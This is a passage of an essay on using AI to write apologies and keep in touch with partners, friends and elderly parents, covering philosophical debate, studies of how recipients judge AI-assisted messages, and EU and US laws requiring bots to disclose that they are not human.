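Much of what partners do for each other doesn't have to meet this standard. Suppose a man has agreed to mow the lawn, but he is slow and leaves marks in the soil, so he pays a gardener. His partner gets a better lawn and has no reason to object. Then her sister dies, and because he isn't good at comforting people either, he pays a psychologist to do it. The psychologist may be far better at it, but his partner wanted comfort from him.

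Battisti calls the duty to mow the lawn outcome-based, because only the result matters. The duty to console a partner is authenticity-based, which means that the person who owes it has to do it themselves. Couples draw the line in different places, depending on what they can reasonably expect of each other. Some people would be hurt if a partner paid a tutor instead of helping them study for an exam.

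Battisti groups apologising with consoling, and thinks Jamie fails both conditions. Jamie couldn't have come up with these messages and may not fully understand them, so they don't come from the Jamie whom Kia knows. If Jamie uploaded all the couple's past chats, ChatGPT could write in Jamie's usual manner. That would meet the second condition but not the first, because Jamie still wouldn't have thought about what to say. Kia needs to know whether the trust between them has survived the quarrel, and messages written by ChatGPT are poor evidence of that.

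As Battisti admits, the psychologist makes a stronger case than Jamie does, because the grieving woman's partner hands over the whole task. Jamie is sorry, chooses to apologise and reads each message. Whether that is enough depends on how much thinking an apology requires. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz list expressing remorse, taking responsibility and repairing trust among the functions of an apology.

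Jamie can express remorse in borrowed words, but it is harder to take responsibility for something without understanding it. If ChatGPT supplied the explanation of why Kia was hurt and Jamie only agreed that the message sounded good, the apology lacks Jamie's own understanding of the hurt, which matters much more than the phrasing.

### Lavazza's defence of writing with ChatGPT

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, shares some of Battisti's worries but argues that AI can support authenticity when a person uses it reflectively and takes part in the writing. In Lavazza's version of the story, Jamie repeatedly refines the prompt and edits the output until the message seems right.

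Suppose Jamie missed a dinner to celebrate Kia's new job, and starts by telling ChatGPT that Kia is overreacting. ChatGPT drafts an apology for making Kia feel that her work doesn't matter. Jamie is about to delete that line, but remembers doing much the same thing in the spring and adds that to the message. Without ChatGPT, Jamie might have written only "sorry about dinner". Instead, Kia receives an admission that Jamie now believes but might never have reached alone.

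Lavazza also draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that an action has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, even if it goes against their inclinations. On that view, a person who hates apologising but looks for help because they know they owe an apology deserves credit.

Another argument draws on the theory of the extended mind, which holds that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced it in 1998 with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that if the notebook does the job of Otto's memory, it is part of his mind. ChatGPT might likewise be part of how Jamie thinks, and then the apology would be entirely Jamie's own. Lavazza imagines a future in which people reach a language model through a link to the brain, and cases like Jamie's might no longer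 seem like a problem.

Unlike Otto's notebook, which records things he already believed, ChatGPT gives Jamie sentences that Jamie has never thought. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) describes a kind of shared writing that falls between the processes inside a brain and a conversation in which two sides exchange complete utterances. Battisti's Jamie receives complete messages, which is more like a conversation with somebody else. Lavazza's Jamie, who reworks the text line by line, has a better claim to be thinking with the tool. But even if ChatGPT is part of Jamie's mind, millions of other people have the same part, so Kia learns little about Jamie from what it contributes.

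### Battisti's answer

Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, accepts that Lavazza's Jamie does more of the work of apologizing, but objects that Kia can't tell which parts of the apology are Jamie's, so she can't judge whether it meets the standard. She also can't tell whether the relationship could work without the software.

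Battisti would let Jamie use ChatGPT as a proofreader. It could correct typing errors, translate, or point out sentences that Kia might misunderstand. Battisti isn't a native English speaker, and he states in both of his papers that he used ChatGPT for language support.

He also concedes that using ChatGPT openly can show Jamie's commitment and willingness to learn. Kia might then put off her judgement until she sees how Jamie handles the next few quarrels. According to Battisti, Lavazza seems to agree that Kia could still find the apology inadequate if Jamie turns out to have learned nothing.

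Battisti is less sympathetic to the argument from Kant. He replies that authenticity doesn't mean following one's inclinations. An arrogant man who never apologises should do so when he has behaved badly, however much he dislikes it, but he should do it himself. Battisti adds that people can only have a duty to do what they can. If Jamie can manage only a clumsy apology unaided, Jamie owes no more than that for now, but may have a duty to get better at apologising over time.

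That last point shows only that Jamie needn't send the better apology, not that sending it is wrong. The argument about who wrote which part is stronger, but it also applies to apologies written without AI. Kia can't tell where the words in those came from either, since Jamie may have taken the best line from a novel.

Jamie can also solve much of this problem by showing her the chat. She might learn more from what Jamie typed into ChatGPT than from the finished message, although she would also see the part about overreacting.

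### People who struggle for words, and friends who help

Some people feel remorse but freeze when they have to express it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people replied to others who were looking for emotional support. Those who received AI suggestions came to express more empathy than a control group, and people who had struggled at first gained the most. The trial measured expressed empathy, which may not match what people felt, but it is still relevant to those who feel remorse and have trouble expressing it.

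Battisti's second condition is hard for them to meet. The worse Jamie normally is at apologising, the less a fluent apology will resemble the Jamie Kia knows. Anthony's acting classes suggest a solution. Kia could accept a more articulate Jamie if she knew that Jamie had been practising with ChatGPT, but she could hardly do so if Jamie kept the practice secret and its only result was a perfect text message.

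Battisti also accepts AI translation for couples who don't share a first language. Turning a feeling into words is different, because a translator starts with a sentence that already has a meaning. When Jamie writes, "I was jealous about your job and that's why I didn't come", and asks ChatGPT to make it less blunt, the apology is already there. But if Jamie only writes, "Kia is angry, say sorry for me", ChatGPT has to decide what the apology is about. Lavazza's approach most helps people who struggle to put feelings into words, but they can get much of that help within Battisti's limits by writing a bad version first.

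Friends have always helped with such messages, and hardly anyone objects. Battisti doesn't object to a friend asking questions until Jamie understands what went wrong, and he thinks ChatGPT can do the same. But he would object to a friend reading Kia's messages and telling Jamie what to write back, for the same reasons he objects to ChatGPT doing it. The main difference he sees is that a friend may be busy, bad at it or unwilling. Software is always available and seldom refuses, so it could end up writing nearly every apology in a relationship.

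Many people will find this too strict on friends. Suppose a friend tells Jamie that Kia doesn't care about the food and is upset because nobody celebrated her new job. Jamie can see that this is true, be sorry for it, and explain exactly what the apology is for if Kia rings to ask. Help from ChatGPT can be judged by the same test of whether Jamie could explain the apology. Lavazza's Jamie probably could, but Battisti's Jamie might not be able to, because he or she may not fully understand the messages.

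### What 131 public accounts contain

For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public accounts, commentaries and portrayals of real or fictional couples from 2023 to 2026. They searched for phrases such as "used ChatGPT for apology" and "boyfriend using AI to text me". From about 200 Reddit posts, they kept the 55 that explicitly described using AI to draft, edit or interpret a message between partners. They also kept 41 of 300 videos and added 35 essays and news features. Of the 131 items, 62 came from people who had used AI and 26 from partners on the receiving end. The rest were commentary, journalism, advice, satire and advertising.

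Users most often described AI as being like a translator. One knew they were sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. Others used it to check whether a message was too harsh before sending it, or to interpret their partner's last text. A writer for Business Insider uploaded her whole chat history with her boyfriend, and ChatGPT replied that he was the better communicator. A smaller group used AI to work out what they felt. One couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT replied with a question.

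The receiving partners were mostly unhappy. A wife learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for every apology over several months. One person felt tricked because they had opened up about their feelings and received AI-generated answers. Another complained that their partner consulted ChatGPT at the start of every argument, saying "ChatGPT doesn't have feelings, I DO".

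A few reacted differently. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to difficult conversations they needed to have, and she decided that he cared. Another couple, stuck in a recurring argument about chores, used ChatGPT's voice mode to explain each of them to the other.

### The covert triad

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a third person changes the nature of a relationship between two, because the newcomer can mediate, take sides or profit from a quarrel. Wang and Luppi use the term "covert triad" for a relationship that seems to the recipient to involve only two people but includes an AI system known only to the other partner. The third party in the example of the couple with the chores was not covert, because both partners could hear it.

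In Wang and Luppi's view, an AI becomes the third party in a covert triad once it interprets the partner and suggests what to say to her and why, so a spell-checker doesn't qualify. The AI can be a third party even if none of its words reach her. If Jamie asked ChatGPT what Kia meant, then wrote every reply unaided, Kia would still be arguing with someone who has an adviser she doesn't know about. A friend can also advise Jamie, but Kia probably knows who Jamie's friends are and can ask what they said. She also hasn't agreed to let Jamie give her messages to a software company. One person in an earlier study that Wang and Luppi cite didn't want to paste a partner's texts into AI because "it's also their texts".

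### Having a feeling and wording it

Sociologists use "emotional labor" for the work of managing feelings to meet the demands of a job or relationship. Wang and Luppi divide it into "feeling labor", which is having the emotion, and "articulation labor", which is putting it into words a partner can take in. Someone else can do the articulation labor of an apology, but not the feeling labor.

Much of the disagreement between the couples is about what makes a message authentic. Many users think a message is authentic if the feeling behind it is theirs, and one compared using AI to choosing a greeting card. Their critics, including many of the partners, think that finding the words is part of what makes it authentic. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes research in which the senders themselves felt guilty after using AI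 to write heartfelt messages to their loved ones.

The two kinds of work are hard to separate in an apology. Wang and Luppi point out that saying sorry is part of the act of apologising as well as a report of a feeling. To choose the words, ChatGPT also has to predict how Kia will take them, which means interpreting her. And the person who couldn't tell anger from hurt got help identifying the feeling itself. So "the feelings are mine" is a weaker defence than it sounds, because Jamie's feeling may be real without being about what hurt Kia.

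A greeting card is a poor comparison because Kia can see that a card company printed the verse, and the verse doesn't respond to anything she has said. ChatGPT's message answers her point by point, which suggests to her that Jamie has considered each point.

### What the accounts can't show

Wang and Luppi chose varied and informative cases to develop their ideas and don't claim that the accounts are representative. The sample can't show how many people write to their partners with AI, how many keep it secret or how many partners would mind. Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones, but the search terms favoured accounts of difficulty and discovery. The sample also misses posts from partners who never found out, and is likely to underrepresent those who found out but didn't mind, since they had little reason to post.

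The accounts usually give only one side. The husband with the cards might tell a different story, and some of the anonymous Reddit posts may be untrue. People who describe their own use of AI also have a reason to make it sound considerate. Even if every account is accurate, the study can't show that AI harmed these relationships, because a couple who were already fighting might have split up without ChatGPT. The material is also largely Western and comes from sites with young, fairly well-educated users. It does show that people disagree about AI-written apologies in much the same way as Battisti and Lavazza do, and that some partners feel badly deceived when they find out.

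### What telling Kia would change

Jamie should tell Kia about using ChatGPT for the messages whether Battisti or Lavazza is right, because the messages were part of why Kia forgave Jamie. The two philosophers disagree about what Jamie would still have to put right afterwards. If Battisti is right, telling Kia would end the deception, but Jamie would still not have apologised to her. If Lavazza is right and Jamie did enough of the thinking, telling her may leave nothing more to put right.

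Public opinion is closer to Battisti's view. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. According to the University of Kent, participants saw people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows as less caring and less authentic, even when those people were honest about it and gave good reasons. Participants were far less critical of using AI for practical tasks such as computer code, which is consistent with Battisti's lawn example.

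One version of the test, described in an article from the University of Guelph, is close to Lavazza's proposal. The user openly took ideas and feedback from AI without copying its text, but participants still thought less of people who did this for an apology. Wang and Luppi also cite a 2026 experiment on intimate messages, in which a brief admission only partly made up for the AI's involvement.

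Most people could be judging Lavazza's careful co-writer too harshly, so these results don't prove Battisti right. Participants in the British studies were also judging other people's use of AI, which is easier to condemn than a partner's attempt to make peace. But Jamie can't count on a confession to restore the value the apology seemed to have.

An agreement made beforehand could do more, because it could change what partners owe each other. According to Battisti, which tasks partners must do themselves depends on what they can reasonably expect of each other. If Jamie and Kia agree in January that either of them may use ChatGPT to find the right words, Kia can't reasonably expect Jamie to write an apology without it in March. Using it may then not be a failure even by Battisti's standard, though Kia could still expect Jamie to know what the apology was for.

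Without such an agreement, Jamie needs to tell Kia how much ChatGPT did. If Jamie used it to work out why she was upset, Jamie can apologise again in person, where Kia can ask questions. That is fairly easy after one quarrel, but harder for the husband who used ChatGPT for months of apologies, because his wife may have to reconsider every quarrel she thought they had settled.

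## AI messages and calls to friends and relatives

Friends and relatives expect to hear from each other even when nothing is wrong. People easily neglect this routine contact, and some companies now sell software that handles it. In *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents*, Cox (2025) tried one such service, inTouch, for the news site 404 Media. The service phones an elderly parent and then reports to the son or daughter who set it up.

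### How inTouch works

Mashable's *No time to call grandma?* (2025) reports that the founder, Vassili Le Moigne, had moved from France to the United States and struggled to keep in touch with his ageing mother. His service costs about $30 a month. Suppose Katie signs up her father, who is ill and lives alone.

1. Katie says whom the service should call. The options include a parent, a grandparent and a "relative with dementia". She can also suggest topics.
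2. The company advises her to explain the calls to her father first and offers some wording.
3. An AI voice called Mary rings him at a regular time and talks for 10 to 15 minutes, according to Speech Technology's *inTouch Launches AI Conversational Companion*. It has more than 1,400 questions about family and life history to choose from, and it can refer back to earlier calls.
4. Katie receives a summary with a label such as "bad mood" or "neutral mood". The app can also alert her if he seems low or misses several calls.
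5. The two can send messages through Mary. His spoken message reaches Katie as a text, and Mary reads her typed ones aloud to him.

Cox invented a grandfather who liked Mario games and could no longer ride his motorcycle. On the calls, the AI discussed these topics to some extent. Cox's mother heard clips and thought the voice was too fast and business-like, and that it sounded like an automated cold call. A few months later, Le Moigne told Mashable that the company had learned to slow the speech down and leave long pauses for older people.

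The company says the calls keep parents mentally sharp, give them companionship and preserve family stories. Its evidence is mostly accounts of satisfied customers, such as Heliette, a 90-year-old in France who talks to Mary about her wartime childhood. These accounts don't show whether the calls make older people in general less lonely, since any company can find some happy customers.

### What the father knows

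In the suggested wording, Katie tells her father that a service will call every morning to check on him and chat. The wording, as Cox quotes it, doesn't mention AI or the mood label. But le Moigne writes in *The most frequent question about inTouch?* that older people always know they are talking to an AI, and he told Mashable that Mary says so in the first call. If Katie follows the script, her father learns this from the AI rather than from her.

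Once the recipient knows that Mary is an AI, it acts as Katie's agent but doesn't take her place. He can still rely on the messages it passes on, so if Mary reads out "I'll come on Sunday", Katie has promised to come.

Le Moigne also refused to let customers give Mary a relative's voice, because "we thought this wouldn't be right". But a copied voice needn't deceive anyone. Noufi and Ravi (2026), in *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, had an AI ring 36 people aged 65 and over once a week for eight weeks, in the voice of a relative or friend each had nominated. Participants completed 284 of 288 calls, and eight rang the AI again after the paid study ended. Their loneliness didn't change significantly, and without a control group the study couldn't have shown that the calls caused any change. Participants also reported some friction over whose voice it was.

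Telling the father about the AI doesn't settle what Katie may learn from the calls. He might tell Mary that he has stopped taking his tablets, or that he finds Katie bossy. Heliette says of Mary, "I tell her everything". Someone who talks that freely needs to know that the family gets a summary. A From Guilt to Good podcast episode about Donna, a similar service, argues that the older person should control whether the family sees the summaries. Mary could ask him at the end of each call whether to share the summary, and he and Katie could agree in advance on exceptions for emergencies. Mashable also reports that inTouch doesn't retain the conversations, but Mary can recall earlier ones, so inTouch must keep some record of what he said.

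He may not feel free to refuse either. He can let the phone ring, but Katie then gets an alert, and he has already been told, in the suggested script, that answering is important. Many parents would put up with the calls to stop their children worrying. A parent with dementia may also forget that Mary is an AI. Heliette knows she is talking to an AI and says it still felt like talking to a person. Someone who has forgotten could come to believe that Mary is a person, so a reminder in the first call isn't enough.

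Cox's mother said she would "feel terrible" because the calls would mean her children couldn't be bothered to phone. She already understood what the service was, so more disclosure wouldn't help her. Le Moigne says he wants to add to family calls, not replace them, and that he flies to see his mother every two weeks, so his mother has little reason to feel neglected. A parent whose children rarely phone may react very differently to the same calls.

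### Affection on a timer

BroApp, a phone app from 2014, sent affectionate texts to a user's girlfriend on a schedule. Unlike Mary's calls, these texts worked as intended only if the girlfriend didn't know an app was sending them.

A user could reasonably defend a scheduled "happy birthday" text by saying that he meant every word and that the text is no worse than a standing order for flowers. The same defence is poor for "just thinking of you", because the woman who gets that text takes it to mean that he was thinking of her when it arrived, and he may not have been.

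A timer can't answer her, however. If she replies that she has had a dreadful day, he has to write back himself, or the next cheerful text will reveal that his messages are automated. An AI agent with access to his messages can answer replies itself, as Zhadan's program did when he connected it to Telegram.

Suppose Katie tells such an agent to keep in touch with her old friend Ruth. Ruth writes that she hates her new job. The agent replies sympathetically, asks about her boss, and asks again a week later. It keeps up the correspondence more reliably than Katie ever did, but Katie doesn't know that Ruth is unhappy.

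### How people judge a friend who had help

Bingjie Liu and colleagues tested a much milder case in 2023, as ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* reports. They asked 208 adults online to imagine a long-standing friend called Taylor. Participants wrote to Taylor about a situation such as burnout or a conflict with a colleague, and got a reply. The researchers told some of them that Taylor had revised the reply alone, others that AI had helped, and the rest that another person had helped. Participants who were told that AI had helped thought Taylor had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it.

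Help from another person did about as much damage as help from AI. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports that the two didn't differ significantly on any of the main measures. That suggests people minded that Taylor had handed over some of the work, whether to AI or to a person. But with 208 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The six larger British studies by Claessens and colleagues did find one, which *Human 2.0?* summarises as people judging help from AI more harshly than help from a person.

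Zhu and Molnar showed people emails, including a thank-you from a close friend. Across all their scenarios, the penalty for known AI use was very large, at 1.69 standard deviations, though this was for a sender who hadn't changed a word of the AI's text. The penalty disappeared when nobody mentioned AI, with a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations.

Another group was told that AI might have written the message, and their ratings allow a rough estimate of how likely they thought that was. The average rating was 0.39 when people knew a human had written the message, −0.94 when they knew AI had, and 0.13 when they were unsure. If the unsure group weighted the two possibilities by how likely each seemed, they put the chance of AI at (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or about 20%. The same calculation gives 18% for the thank-you email. Participants also estimated that 34% of their own friends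 and relatives had ever used AI for messages, compared with 42% of Americans in general.

Using AI doesn't seem to make people more likely to suspect that others are using it. In The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans, in which frequent AI users were just as likely as everyone else to assume that a person had written the message. So Ruth probably won't suspect that an agent wrote Katie's messages, even if she has an agent of her own.

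One explanation for the penalty comes from *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which found that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. On that account, Ruth learns less about Katie from a kind message with that label, but needn't decide that Katie is a bad friend. The penalty may not apply to every kind of message, since *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about texts.

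### Experiments with live partners

Taylor was imaginary, and the effects of AI help are smaller and sometimes positive when people deal with real partners. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied smart replies, the short suggested answers that a user can tap instead of typing. They paired up 438 online workers to discuss how their employment platform should handle unfairly rejected work. They randomly chose who saw the suggestions, and nobody knew whether a partner had them.

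Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people who could use them sent about 10% more messages a minute. The more a partner used them, the more cooperative and friendly that partner seemed. At the average rate of use, the partner's cooperation rating rose by an estimated two points or so on a questionnaire with seven items, each scored from 1 to 7.

But the more people suspected a partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and friendly, and the more domineering, they rated that partner. Their suspicions were only slightly accurate, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so some people were suspected of using smart replies when they hadn't. The study can't show that suspicion caused the low ratings, because people who find a partner cold may then suspect them of using smart replies.

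In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations were more negative when the suggested replies were negative, such as "I don't get it", than when they were positive or Google's ordinary ones. Much of the benefit of suggested replies therefore seems to come from their tone.

Newer writing tools produced a similar result when money was at stake. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,637 people. One player wrote a message asking another to send points. The points were tripled, and the writer decided how many to give back. Some writers had an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. In the first experiment, the tool made no clear difference to how much readers trusted the writers. In the second, readers sent slightly fewer points to writers who had used it, but AI use explained only about 1%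 of the variation. Telling readers about the AI didn't change this. Writers with AI also earned more trust per minute of writing.

In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental site. Readers distrusted hosts they thought had used AI, but only when they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Some readers in Purcell and colleagues' second experiment also saw a mixture, with labels, but the labels had no clear effect, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 finding.

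Other studies have found the penalty without showing participants a mixture of AI and human writing. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed each of 547 people a single work email or social media post. People trusted it less if they learned that AI had written it or helped to write it. Zhu and Molnar's participants also saw only one message each. Perhaps the penalty no longer depends on seeing a mixture because people already assume that they encounter both kinds of writing.

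The subject of the message probably matters too. Hohenstein's pairs wanted to agree on a list, and Purcell's wanted to earn money. A clear, friendly message was enough for either purpose, whoever worded it. Unlike them, Ruth is hoping that the other person cares about her.

### Attention as part of friendship

Aristotle held that friends wish each other well, know that they do, and spend their lives together sharing conversation and thought. In *Friendship and the Self* (1998), the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett write that, through such sharing, close friends let each other's interests direct them and each other's views of them shape how they see themselves. Katie might try pottery only because Ruth loves it, and Ruth might realise that she is stubborn because Katie teases her about it.

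On this account, attention is part of the friendship, as well as a sign that Katie values it. Ruth can't influence Katie through messages Katie doesn't read. The agent could send Katie a summary, as inTouch does, to tell her that Ruth dislikes her job. But if the agent has also told Ruth that she always picks bosses like her mother, and Ruth has started to believe it, then software has changed how Ruth sees herself, and she thinks an old friend did.

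People seem to want more from others than good replies. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the preference its title describes, and in one of its studies participants even thought the AI's replies showed more effort than the human ones. People may want another person to have spent time on them, which an AI reply can't give them.

Ruth can't reliably tell from her feelings whether Katie is paying attention. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 German students spend about 15 minutes exchanging answers with a partner, using questions designed to make strangers feel close. On emotional topics, students felt closer to an AI that they believed was human than to real people. The researchers attribute this to the AI revealing more about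 itself, though it was speaking as fictional characters. Telling students that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness but didn't remove it.

The students grew closer to partners who never read what they wrote, because the researchers had collected all the human and AI partners' answers in advance.

Friends don't need to give each other this kind of attention all the time. A message like "Running ten minutes late" needs none, and nobody is wronged if software sends it. As with the tasks that Battisti thinks partners must do themselves, friends will disagree about which messages need it. Most people would think a message about Ruth's misery at work does.

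### Whether help is better than silence

Defenders of AI help can reply that without it, people often send no message at all. Suppose Ruth's mother dies, and Katie is so afraid of saying the wrong thing that she sends nothing for two weeks. Then ChatGPT helps her finish a letter. Ruth is better off with the letter, and Katie had been thinking about her the whole time and only needed help finding the words.

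Interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) give this reply some support. The 26 interviewees, most of them Chinese, were aged 19 to 30 and had asked AI how to handle a relationship. In close relationships, they mostly wanted ideas from the AI and preferred to choose the words themselves. One woman, Coco, had lost all her money in a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. After the AI suggested that they were worried, she told them how she felt, and she has since told them more about her life.

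Most interviewees also saw it as a sign of effort when somebody consulted AI about them. Kelly almost cried when she learned her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, and one called it a shortcut. All 26 used AI this way themselves, so they had reason to be generous. They were also judging requests for advice more than finished messages. Kelly's mother had spent time trying to understand her daughter, but would have spent very little if an agent had chatted for her.

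The comparison with silence also has to hold over time. One letter that Katie would never have finished without the agent is a clear gain. If the agent then takes over the texts she used to write, Ruth has lost something, even though she hears from Katie more often. Wan and Hwang's interviews offer some reassurance, because the people who found the advice most useful tended to need it less later. But they were learning to manage without it, and someone whose agent does all the writing gets no such practice.

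Warm messages from an agent can be worse for Ruth than silence, because they hide the fact that Katie has drifted away. If Ruth hears nothing for three months, she may be hurt, but she can tell that something has changed, and she can ask what is wrong or turn to another friend.

Software can help people keep in touch without writing their messages for them. *Human 2.0?* describes Sunny, a chatbot that prompted people to send friends messages of appreciation or gratitude. Over ten days, its users reported greater well-being and self-esteem than a comparison group. The results concern only the senders, but friends who received these messages were right to think that someone had taken the time to write them. An inTouch summary can work similarly if Katie reads that her father has been talking about his schooldays and rings to ask him about them.

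Katie may still hesitate to mention the help. Sahebi and colleagues found that participants thought it important to disclose AI use but rated people lower for doing so, which they call a "disclosure paradox". She can explain the letter by telling Ruth that she was afraid of getting it wrong and asked for help, which is true and may even show that she cares. She has no equally good explanation for three months of automated chat. She could read the whole exchange and ring Ruth to apologise, but Ruth would have to decide again whether to tell her about the job.

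## Laws that require a machine to identify itself

Several laws now require chatbots to tell people that they aren't human. Lawmakers mostly had sales bots, election bots and AI companions in mind, not software that flirts on its user's behalf. Suppose Owen leaves an AI agent to text Katie from his Hinge account, and she thinks she is talking to him. Owen probably hasn't broken the law, and whether anyone else has depends on where he and Katie live.

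### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

If Owen and Katie live in Dublin, the European Union's AI Act applies to the company behind the agent, even if that company is based outside the EU. Article 50(1) places the duty on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The provider must design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is AI by the time the interaction starts.

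The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents very much like Owen's, which deal with other people while "managing correspondence". Such an agent must reveal that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, so Katie would read something like "I'm an AI system writing for Owen". The agent must also tell her what it is if she asks. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them to help the authorities that enforce it.

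The Commission doesn't accept a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that people can't see, or the bare word "assistant" as sufficient notice. In N.Z. v. Fenix, a mention of third parties helped OnlyFans, but by the Commission's standard it would be inadequate if software were writing the messages. The Commission also expects periodic reminders where people may be confused or become attached, so telling a parent with dementia once that Mary is an AI probably wouldn't be enough.

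Article 50(1) exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and the Commission's examples include an AI undercover agent. It also exempts cases where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission limits this second exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and says that knowing chatbots exist doesn't mean recognising one in a conversation. That would count against the company behind Owen's agent if it argued that everybody on a dating app now expects chatbots. Hinge wouldn't qualify for the exception, but MoltMatch might, since its users know that agents write the messages.

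### Why Owen has no duty under the Act

The Act calls a person or organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer", but the definition leaves out personal, non-professional use. Courting Katie is a personal activity, so Article 50 doesn't require Owen to tell her anything. The Commission applies the same exclusion to private individuals who post deep fakes on social media. The exclusion would presumably also cover the Hinge user who told a match "nah no AI here" about his pictures.

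Even a business that used someone else's agent to flirt for its clients might have no duty of its own. Deployers' duties under Article 50 concern emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data, deep fakes, and text published to inform the public, and private flirting is none of these. A business that built its own chatbot, as the OnlyFans agency NEO did, would be a provider and would have to make the chatbot identify itself.

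A programmer like Zhadan is harder to classify because he both built his program and used it privately. The exclusion for personal use covers only deployers, and a private person can also be a provider. If he had done the same thing in Dublin in late 2026, a court could conceivably hold that he had to notify his matches because he wrote the software, even though someone who bought the same program would not have to.

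Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction, so whether it applies also depends on how much the agent does. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to the five levels of delegation.

| Level of delegation | Must the system identify itself to Katie? |
|---|---|
| Polishing | No, because Owen sends the message himself |
| Drafting | No, for the same reason |
| Sending after approval | No, if Owen properly reviews each message; probably yes, if he approves them unread |
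| Sending alone | Yes |
| Dealing with another agent | No, as long as the exchange isn't meant to reach a person; yes, once an agent writes to Katie herself |

The Commission says a company can't avoid the duty merely by letting people review messages, so an "approve" button wouldn't be enough.

### When Article 50 took effect

The EU AI Act's duty to identify interactive systems has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment made shortly beforehand postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The amendment also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start adding the machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires to their output. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator,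 confirms that the delay doesn't extend to systems that talk to people.

The marking rule could eventually help Katie recognize AI-written jokes that Owen pastes in himself, but only if the mark survives copying and she has a tool to read it.

If Owen's agent never identifies itself, Katie can complain to the national authority. The authority can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two. Dating apps that only carry the messages aren't liable under the Act, though the Commission encourages them to help people detect AI-generated content.

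### California's bot law

California's law could reach Owen himself, because it applies to "any person" who uses a bot. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

1. They use a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
2. They intend to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
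3. They do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
4. They want to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

Owen is using a bot and intends Katie to think it is him, but he isn't breaking this law because he only wants a date. He might be breaking it if he told the agent to charm Katie into voting for his sister in a council election. An OnlyFans agency whose software poses as the creator to sell videos to Californian fans comes much closer to what the law prohibits. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law.

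AB 410, a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes an older rule for phone calls that play a recorded message. A live person must first say what the call is about and which organisation is behind it, then ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording. Under a similar rule for dating, Owen would have to write to Katie himself and ask whether she minded talking to his agent.

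### Companion chatbots in other American laws

Eichen and Leong report in *Chatbot laws* that eleven American states had passed such laws by June 2026. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds that they must have a plan for mental health crises and enforce breaks for minors. Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

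These laws mainly protect people who turn to a chatbot for company. Owen set up the agent, and its maker may not know that Katie exists, though she could argue that she is also a user because she types the messages that the system answers. A company could easily comply by showing the notice only to Owen, who already knows that the agent is a machine. Some states also require a reminder every three hours, as a map in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* shows.

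Utah, California, Colorado and Maine also have more general disclosure laws. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* describes their purpose as ensuring that users know when they are interacting with AI, so Katie would again have to show that she counts as a user.

### China's rules

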